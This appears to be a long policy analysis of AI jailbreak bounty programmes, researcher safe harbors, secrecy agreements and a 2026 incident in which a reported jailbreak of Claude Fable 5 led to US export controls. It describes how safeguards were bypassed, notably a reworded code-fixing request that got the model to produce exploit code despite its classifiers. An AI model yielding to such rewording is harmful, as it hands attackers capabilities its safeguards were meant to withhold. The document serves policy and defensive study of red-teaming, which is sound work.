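If jailbreakers behave the same way, OpenAI's $50,000 may attract a few of the best and hardly affect the rest. That would suit OpenAI, since finding a universal jailbreak of a leading model takes unusual skill. The public would benefit less than OpenAI, because some of the jailbreakers it attracted would otherwise have tested another company's models.

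There are several reasons to be cautious about applying the study to jailbreaks. All its authors have ties to Google, which ran the programme, and they warn that outside events may explain part of the change. Google also publishes a table of rewards for many kinds of flaw, so a participant can estimate what a discovery will earn, whereas the biology bounties set a fixed sum only for complete success. The study also ends before AI tools changed the work. In 2025 people began sending bounty programmes large numbers of worthless reports written with AI, and reviewers sometimes struggled to cope.

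### Who may enter, and who decides who has won

Applicants to OpenAI's 2025 bounty had to give their name, affiliation and track record, and a 150-word plan. The company also invited testers it already trusted. Anthropic says it keeps its programme closed so that it can give participants feedback quickly. That reason is more convincing now that worthless reports are so easy to produce. Developers also have reason to be careful about who practises getting biological weapons advice from their models. But selecting people by their past work favours those the companies already know. A newcomer like the Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's platform might not have got in at the start.

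The programmes used to be short. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to one- or two-month windows for particular products and want bounties that stay open all year. OpenAI's GPT-5 programme accepted applications for only three weeks. Someone who found a jailbreak in October was too late to apply and had little financial reason to tell OpenAI. In July 2026 the company began taking applications continuously, which removed much of this problem, though it still limits the programme to biology.

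The companies also judge the entries themselves. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in both companies' bounties submit their work without seeing the grading rubric, and two companies may rate the same jailbreak very differently. Because a company must pay for any universal jailbreak it accepts, it has one more reason to understate what testers find.

The February 2025 challenge shows how much depends on the judge. Four entrants got answers to the same eight questions, and Anthropic had to decide which of their jailbreaks were universal, with $20,000 at stake. There is no sign that it decided unfairly. It had set out its criteria in the contest guidelines, and it explained its decisions and paid the unsuccessful claimants anyway. It also used Claude to check whether each answer was detailed enough. When it later reviewed the records, it found that 0.26% of these automatic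 verdicts would have been different under a better procedure. Outsiders have no such records for the private programmes, so they can't tell whether the grading there is equally careful.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity to apply. A participant could appeal to an independent expert, and a developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed the decision and counted it in published statistics. Attackers might learn from a full rubric for biological weapons which details matter most, so developers would probably have to share some of it only with the expert. The appeal would still be worth having, because participants who disagree with a developer's decision currently have no one else to appeal to.

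### Paying for silence

Participants in these private bounties sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's covers all jailbreaks in the programme, "even resolved ones". Unlike an embargo, these agreements have no end date.

The companies have serious reasons for secrecy. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could help somebody kill many people, and if it leaks before the developer has responded, anyone can use it. Publishing a jailbreak may be dangerous even after a fix, because a reworded version might still work. The test questions are sensitive too, since they show which steps towards a weapon the developer worries about most.

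Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is needed while a jailbreak still works, but argue that the current secrecy agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Legal scholars have made a similar complaint about ordinary bug bounties, where these agreements are also becoming more common.

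The critics are right that dangerous answers and full prompts, which are much of what the agreements cover, should stay private for a long time, perhaps permanently. Their argument doesn't apply to the fact that somebody broke a model, how long it took or when the company fixed it. AI agents can now rebuild many attacks from a paper, so even a general description of the method needs some care, but a company could check the description before the finder publishes it.

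The agreements may also keep out people whose help the companies want. An academic who signs can't count on publishing the work, so the prize has to make up for the lost paper as well as pay for the time. A participant whose entry is rejected gets no money and can't show the evidence to others. Users of the forum Hacker News raised this objection when OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who was interested in this kind of work wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few forum comments don't show how many skilled people stay away, but OpenAI could find out by asking those it invites.

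Some finders post their jailbreaks on X instead, where they can claim the credit. Others might sell them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder may turn to the black market without legitimate and well-paid channels. Strict secrecy makes the legitimate channel less attractive, so the company has to offer more money to compete.

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the agreements also don't clearly allow the finder to warn the other companies. A participant who jailbreaks GPT-5.6 and then notices that the same prompt works on Claude could violate the contract with OpenAI by telling Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to permit such warnings, as well as reports to governments. This seems the easiest of their proposals to accept, because the recipients have as much reason as OpenAI to keep the details private, and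 Anthropic's cyber channel already lets finders warn other companies.

### What does "no universal jailbreak found" prove?

Anthropic could truthfully report that 183 people had spent 3,000 hours on its prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. To see how much this proves, suppose that people like these participants find one every *h* hours on average, at a steady rate. The chance that they find none in 3,000 hours is then

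e^(−3,000/*h*)

If *h* is 1,000, the chance is about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the test rules out a system that takes such people less than about 1,000 hours to break, but not one that takes longer. A thousand hours is roughly six months' work for one person, or five weeks for a team of five.

The February challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the prototype would also have taken 3,700 hours on average, the 2024 participants still had a 44% chance of finding none in their 3,000 hours. The two defences could therefore have been equally strong, even though only one test produced a universal jailbreak. The tests also used different questions and participants, which makes a comparison even less certain.

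The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful because people learn as they go. In February all four successful entrants finished in the last two days. They may have needed the practice, or the prizes announced on the third day may have made them try harder. In the 2024 test, 183 people who worked about 16 hours each probably repeated many of one another's early attempts. A single team working the same total of about 3,000 hours could have got further.

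The size of the prize also limits what the test can show. A specialist who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere has no financial reason to spend more than 150 hours on a $15,000 prize, even if certain to win it. The test is therefore weak evidence about attackers who would work much longer, such as a well-funded terrorist group or a hostile government, because the jailbreak might be worth far more to them than any prize the companies have offered.

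Participants in the February challenge had two advantages that real attackers would lack. The automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week. In a real service, it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and update them when it saw a new attack. A system that skilled people can break in 3,700 hours under contest conditions may be considerably harder to break in real use.

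When a company publishes neither the hours nor the outcome, outsiders can't make even these rough estimates. OpenAI doubled its prize in July 2026 without saying whether anyone had won the earlier ones. It may have paid a winner and wanted more reports, or it may have found that $25,000 was too little to attract good testers. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent, and how many fully or partially succeeded, none of which would help an attacker. Anthropic published nearly all of this within three days of its February challenge ending.

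## Are outside researchers protected when they test a model?

People who join a bounty programme have the company's permission to attack its model. Most other jailbreakers have no such permission and use an ordinary account, accepting its terms and then sending prompts that those terms forbid. The company can close the account and, in principle, sue the user.

A safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test a system in good faith, would remove most of this risk. According to HackerOne, most organisations that invite reports of ordinary software flaws already promise not to sue the people who send them. Most AI companies have not extended that promise to jailbreaks.

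### What a tester risks

The first risk is breaching the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 ICML conference paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several smaller companies prohibited jailbreaking. Their terms let them close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or go to court. The companies wrote these rules to deter criminals, but the rules also apply to researchers who send the same prompts.

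Account suspension is the most likely consequence. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest, but withheld most of the details to protect them. The one case they describe concerns copyright rather than jailbreaks. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, helped to show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refunds, which soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blocked credit cards and email addresses to prevent new sign-ups. An academic who uses one account for several projects may lose access for all of them if it is suspended.

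A lawsuit would be more serious. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or exceeds the authorisation they have. A jailbreaker with an account is allowed to send prompts, but the company could argue that this permission does not include prompts its terms forbid. That argument has looked weaker since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, but no ruling has clearly settled whether the law covers jailbreaks.

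Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might claim that its safeguards are such measures. The claim seems weak for a filter that blocks weapons advice, which has nothing to do with copyright, but a researcher might still have to pay a lawyer to contest it.

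Some violations of both laws are also crimes. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". It is unclear whether a model that writes something offensive has a security flaw. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

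Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal risk is real, but none of their examples involves an AI developer suing someone over a jailbreak. The researchers cite legal action against people who tested ordinary software, and OpenAI's claim that the *New York Times* had in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit. NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX all announced under their own names that they had broken GPT-5, apparently without fear of being sued. A student without an employer's lawyers could reasonably be more cautious.

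### Two promises, and what researchers would owe in return

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue under Section 1201, would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, and would waive the terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say the work was done in good faith. No company can promise immunity from prosecution, so the proposal leaves that to governments.

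The technical safe harbor deals with suspensions. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it had closed by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this:

- A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance and give them access through its own account keys. It would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar part for researchers who study Meta's social media data.
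- A company could keep control of access but offer a proper appeal after a suspension, with published criteria and reasons for each decision, ideally reviewed by outsiders.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them was illegal. They would not disrupt the service or harm its users. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

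The paper's evidence on company policies is fairly good. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. The existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Such a promise gives researchers little protection in a dispute, because the company that wants to sue also decides whether the promise applies.

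The evidence that these policies deter research is weaker. It comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They call this "an imperfect sample" because it leaves out everyone who had decided not to do such research. Those people are the most likely to have been deterred. But many of the authors test models themselves and would benefit from the protection they propose. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers with less standing were afraid of losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at the same companies.

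An open letter accompanying the proposal asked companies for basic protections and fairer access, and more than 350 people signed it, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the paper, took the case to policymakers in June 2024. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, they pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect people who look for security flaws, but not yet those who look for safety flaws. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

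### Could a criminal pose as a researcher?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection would depend on what people did rather than who they said they were, so a criminal who wanted help with a weapon would not be protected just for claiming to do research. Anyone who relied on the safe harbor would have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. A person who sold a jailbreak or used the answers it produced to hurt someone could not show that. The company could still act against misuse, and illegal conduct would remain illegal.

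*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, would likewise protect researchers from lawsuits and suspensions, but only if they could show they had met the conditions. Companies could promise this protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

This answer works well for lawsuits. A court has time to examine what somebody did, and a criminal planning an attack is unlikely to worry about a civil claim over terms of service.

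The argument for protecting researchers is less convincing for account suspensions. A developer that sees an account extracting instructions for a pathogen has to decide quickly whether to cut it off. If it waits and the user turns out to have lied about doing research, it can't take the answers back. So it makes sense for the company to suspend first and hear an appeal later, at least for the most dangerous subjects. An honest researcher would lose some time, and possibly the chance to be the first to report a jailbreak. Approving researchers in advance avoids the interruption, but it favours people already known to a university or company.

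An appeal also doesn't help researchers who have been flagged but not suspended. A model such as GPT-6 Astra may refuse them more readily, so a tester who has sent hundreds of forbidden prompts may wrongly conclude that a jailbreak has stopped working when it would still work for a new user. Under a good technical safe harbor, the company would at least tell approved testers when a flag was affecting the model's responses.

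### The Copyright Office says no

The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from Section 1201 every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including bias. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, was in favour.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, advised against the proposed exemption for AI security research. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted all of her recommendations, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Perlmutter agreed that trustworthy AI was important but thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address the problem. The main reason, quoted in Law360's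 *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the harms arose from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from Section 1201. Suzy Wilson, another official at the Office, said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

Perlmutter's reasoning supports half of what Longpre and colleagues argued. If researchers' main problem is that companies control the accounts, an exemption from copyright law would not have restored anyone's account. But the refusal still hurt researchers, because it did not establish that bypassing a safeguard is legal under Section 1201. That uncertainty will last until at least the next round, due in 2027.

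### HackerOne's terms and the European code

Private organisations and European regulators have since gone further than the Copyright Office. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard safe-harbor terms for AI research. It says its terms agree with recommendations including the policy memo by Klyman and colleagues and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 proposal behind FLARE-AI.

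A company that adopts HackerOne's terms agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party sues them. The terms expressly cover attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. HackerOne also advises that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively. This advice addresses the complaint about Anthropic's and Meta's "sole discretion".

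The terms have some important limits:

- Companies have to choose them. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programmes, but the AI version is optional.
- They apply only to systems that the company owns or controls. A start-up that builds a chatbot on GPT-5.6 can promise not to sue, but it can't make that promise for OpenAI.
- Adopting them doesn't change which systems a programme covers.
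- HackerOne describes protection from legal action, and does not promise that a researcher's account will stay open.

The last gap matters because suspension is the more likely risk. A company should have no grounds to suspend a researcher who is exempt from its terms of service, but automated systems may close the account before anyone checks whether the exemption applies.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Suspending an evaluator's account in revenge would clearly be technical retaliation.

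Evaluators must meet five conditions in return. They must not deliberately:

1. disrupt the model's availability without permission;
2. access or misuse users' confidential data in breach of EU law;
3. use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
4. use their findings to threaten anyone.

Researchers must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure. That procedure may not let the company block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The Code's example is findings whose publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

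This promise is much stronger than anything the companies had offered by themselves, but it may not protect the typical jailbreaker. It appears in a passage about evaluators to whom a company gives access under its own selection criteria, so it may not cover a hobbyist with an ordinary account or a firm that never applied. The condition about public safety is also open to dispute, because a company could argue that obtaining working instructions for a chemical weapon is itself a significant risk, even if the evaluator shows them to nobody else.

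The exception to the 30-day limit could cover many of the most important jailbreaks, such as those the biology bounties reward. And the Code binds only the companies that signed it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused.

### Do the companies' own policies cover jailbreaks?

The main companies' latest policies still mostly exclude them. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 survey.

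| Company | Wording on jailbreaks | Protection for someone who tests without an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside the security bounty; separate programmes accept some kinds | Unclear; Anthropic alone judges good faith under the bounty's safe harbor |
| OpenAI | Outside its vulnerability policy and public safety bounty; private campaigns accept some kinds | Unclear; its 2024 extension covered academic safety research |
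| Google DeepMind | Outside its disclosure programme | No clear protection |
| Meta | Outside its disclosure programme | No clear protection; its 2024 safe harbor covered only security research |
| SpaceXAI | Outside its bounty programme, which gives an email address instead | No clear protection |

In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic puts jailbreaks "out of scope" but asks people who find one to email it with enough detail to repeat the attack. It promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Since the policy is about flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure, a person who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that the promise applies. In HackerOne's record of the policy, the entries for HackerOne's two standard safe harbors are blank, although an earlier Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed, was marked as having the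 older one.

The bounty's rules would also be a poor fit for jailbreak research if they applied. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as is "minimally required" to prove it exists. One demonstration is usually enough to prove a software flaw, but proving that a jailbreak is universal takes more than one.

Anthropic has made some progress on protecting outside researchers. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 invites anyone to submit one, so testers have a good argument that the company authorised their work. Its *Safeguards* help pages now include guidance on appeals and on exceptions to its usage policy. Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process there in 2024.

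OpenAI's protections are just as unclear. It welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" on its disclosure page and refers them to the rules of its bug bounty. But OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy for publicly catalogued software flaws and tells people to use dedicated channels. Its public safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks. An academic might still be able to rely on the 2024 extension. A hobbyist or a security firm would have a weaker case, since neither is obviously doing academic research.

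A company may exclude jailbreaks from its bounty only because it doesn't want to pay for them, not because it objects to the research. But bounty policies also contain companies' promises not to sue, so excluding jailbreaks tends to remove that protection too. A company could easily state that it pays nothing for most jailbreaks but won't sue or ban anyone who reports one under reasonable rules.

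### Does fear of lawsuits discourage companies from acknowledging reports?

A safe harbor protects the person who sends a report, but the company that receives it may worry that the report could be used against it in a lawsuit. To prove negligence, victims generally have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care to prevent a harm it could have foreseen.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support this argument by citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could discourage developers from documenting their models' risks. They also cite SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 but withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

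That episode shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Ignoring an email is also a poor legal strategy, because the email still exists and the silence makes the company look careless. A company that fixed the weakness could at least show that it had tried. Fear of liability therefore explains a policy of not inviting jailbreak reports, such as Google's or Meta's, better than it explains SpaceXAI's failure to answer a report it had already received.

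OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit the theory well, since they pay people to send them written evidence that their safeguards have failed. Their confidentiality agreements keep those reports from the public, but normally not from a court. Either the two companies think the information is worth the legal risk, or they expect a record of finding and fixing jailbreaks to help them in court, in which case liability can encourage safety work as well as secrecy.

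The EU has tried to reduce the fear of keeping records. In the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This helps only a little with jailbreaks, because it concerns companies' reports of serious incidents, and most jailbreak reports describe something that has not yet hurt anybody. A victim's lawyer also doesn't need an admission if the report proves that the company knew. Legislators could go further and specify that acknowledging a report is not itself evidence of negligence, while still letting victims rely on a failure to act.

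### Would safe harbors change what gets tested?

Nobody seems to have measured how the lack of protection affects researchers, but there is some evidence that it influences their choices. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the research they knew of focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Llama was popular partly because researchers could run it on their own computers, where nobody could suspend them. OpenAI's models were popular because many people used them and the company often enforced its rules loosely. Some researchers also seemed to choose milder attacks, or text instead of images, because they didn't know how a company would react.

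Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 survey report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social media platform X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. This suggests that legal threats can change what people study, though X's owner was much more openly hostile than those of most AI companies, and people may not always report their own motives accurately.

Many jailbreakers don't seem to need a safe harbor, since security firms, academics and anonymous hobbyists have published jailbreaks for years in breach of companies' terms. A promise not to sue probably wouldn't produce many more screenshots of Molotov cocktail instructions, because people already publish plenty of them at little risk.

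Protection would probably matter more for slower work on dangerous subjects, such as the five-hour attack on biological safeguards by Davies's team. An outsider who tried the same from an ordinary account would send a long series of alarming prompts and might well be suspended before finishing. The present rules may therefore push people without special access towards quick, shallow jailbreaks, though this is only an inference from how the rules work.

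HackerOne could test the effect of its AI terms without much difficulty. It knows which companies have adopted them and when, so it could compare the number and severity of the reports those companies received before and after, much as Wang and colleagues did when Google raised its rewards. Companies that had not adopted the terms would serve as a comparison group. A survey could cover people who considered testing a model but decided against it, since they would not appear in the report data.

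## What happened when a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline?

After Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and in June 2026 Anthropic switched the model off for everyone for more than two weeks. The researchers had little need for a safe harbor, because Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers its models to cloud customers.

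### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable therefore came with classifiers to block dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable and posted screenshots of answers about explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It said a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon. This definition is rather narrow, since Anthropic also counts refusal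 training as a safeguard and Pliny had apparently got past some refusals. But if Anthropic described the answers correctly, they were no more useful to an attacker than the Molotov cocktail instructions from GPT-5.

Amazon's researchers were testing Fable in the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they found it would identify software flaws if asked in a certain way, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

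At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

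US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign. By about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all customers.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, though only for a small group of defenders.

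Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

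### Four accounts of the same report

Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. In its 12 June statement, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying this standard for recalls to everyone would stop all new releases by the leading developers.

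Anthropic had a strong financial incentive to describe the jailbreak as trivial, because investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and it had filed to sell shares to the public. On 30 June it disclosed that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which it had not mentioned in its first account on 12 June.

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks, and that Amazon doesn't share details of those discussions. This suggests that the government approached Amazon. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the same. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy raised the matter himself. Both accounts could be true if officials had already asked Amazon for feedback.

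As a major investor, Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and the Miami Herald reports that the shutdown affected Amazon's cloud business. But a cloud provider is an obvious target for hackers, and Amazon was among the first companies to use Mythos to find flaws in its own software. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. That makes it less likely that he wanted to single out Anthropic, although he must have known that Anthropic got on badly with the administration.

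The government's explanation emerged gradually, mostly from people who had not signed the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the first public account on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that a partner trusted by both sides had reported the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. New Kerala (2026) reported that Sacks also said Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, and that he could not see how a jailbreak of such a weapon could be anything but serious.

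Unnamed officials went further. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. That is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic source's account of an unexplained 90-minute ultimatum. Both sides agree that Anthropic argued about severity that Friday instead of taking the model down.

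Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the most formal account in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that no other department had needed to review the decision, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, was responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If they already thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see how their work could have justified the order. But they may have done the tests later, and even a strong safeguard may not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model.

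The administration already had grievances against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Officials were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The *Washington Post*, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

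Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer who objected to secrecy agreements, appears to be the only outside expert who had read the report when the controls came in. Anthropic had asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her firm, Luta Security, that the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris does not regard this as a bypass, because defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and check the result.

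She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an extract posted by Willison (2026). She does have a long-standing position on the subject, having spent years helping to renegotiate an international agreement whose export controls had accidentally covered defensive security work. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she was criticising a department she advises. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), an unnamed source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer might have made matters worse.

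About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report. The letter shows how much defenders value this kind of help from a model, but it is not independent evidence about what Amazon found.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic repeated the tasks from the report on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

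This is good evidence about the answers in the report, since an attacker who can get an exploit from Haiku gains nothing by tricking Fable into writing it. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers chose flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves. Such flaws are convenient for checking whether a model will comply, but testing on them reveals little about how much more it could do on harder code.

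A better test would take flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and count how many Fable finds when given the reworded request. Anthropic would be right that the jailbreak was minor if Fable found hardly any, but Sacks would have a point if it found most of them, because a few ordinary words would have made the public model nearly as good at finding flaws as the restricted one. Anthropic's account of the episode gives no result for such a test, though the company could publish the totals without naming the flaws.

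A government official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. By that standard, the jailbreak was dangerous only if it unlocked abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked, and no official has publicly presented evidence that it did.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers should and should not block. It classed fixing simple flaws as harmless and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. It classed developing exploits as high-risk, which meant the classifiers should block it. By these rules, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was routine, but Fable should not have written the one piece of exploit code, even if Haiku could easily have written it.

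### What the new classifier changed

To get Fable back online, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post includes only CAISI's general opinion of the safeguards.

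When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so an attacker attempting the tasks in Amazon's report may lose almost nothing by being blocked. The classifier adds protection only if the same wording could have got Fable 5 to do something that Opus 4.8 can't, which Anthropic denies had happened. The classifier could still be a sensible precaution against harder tasks that Amazon's researchers did not try.

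The classifier now flags more harmless requests from ordinary programmers, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Even a small error rate matters when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the classifier wrongly diverts 1% of the others. It would then divert about 100 harmless requests for every real attempt it caught.

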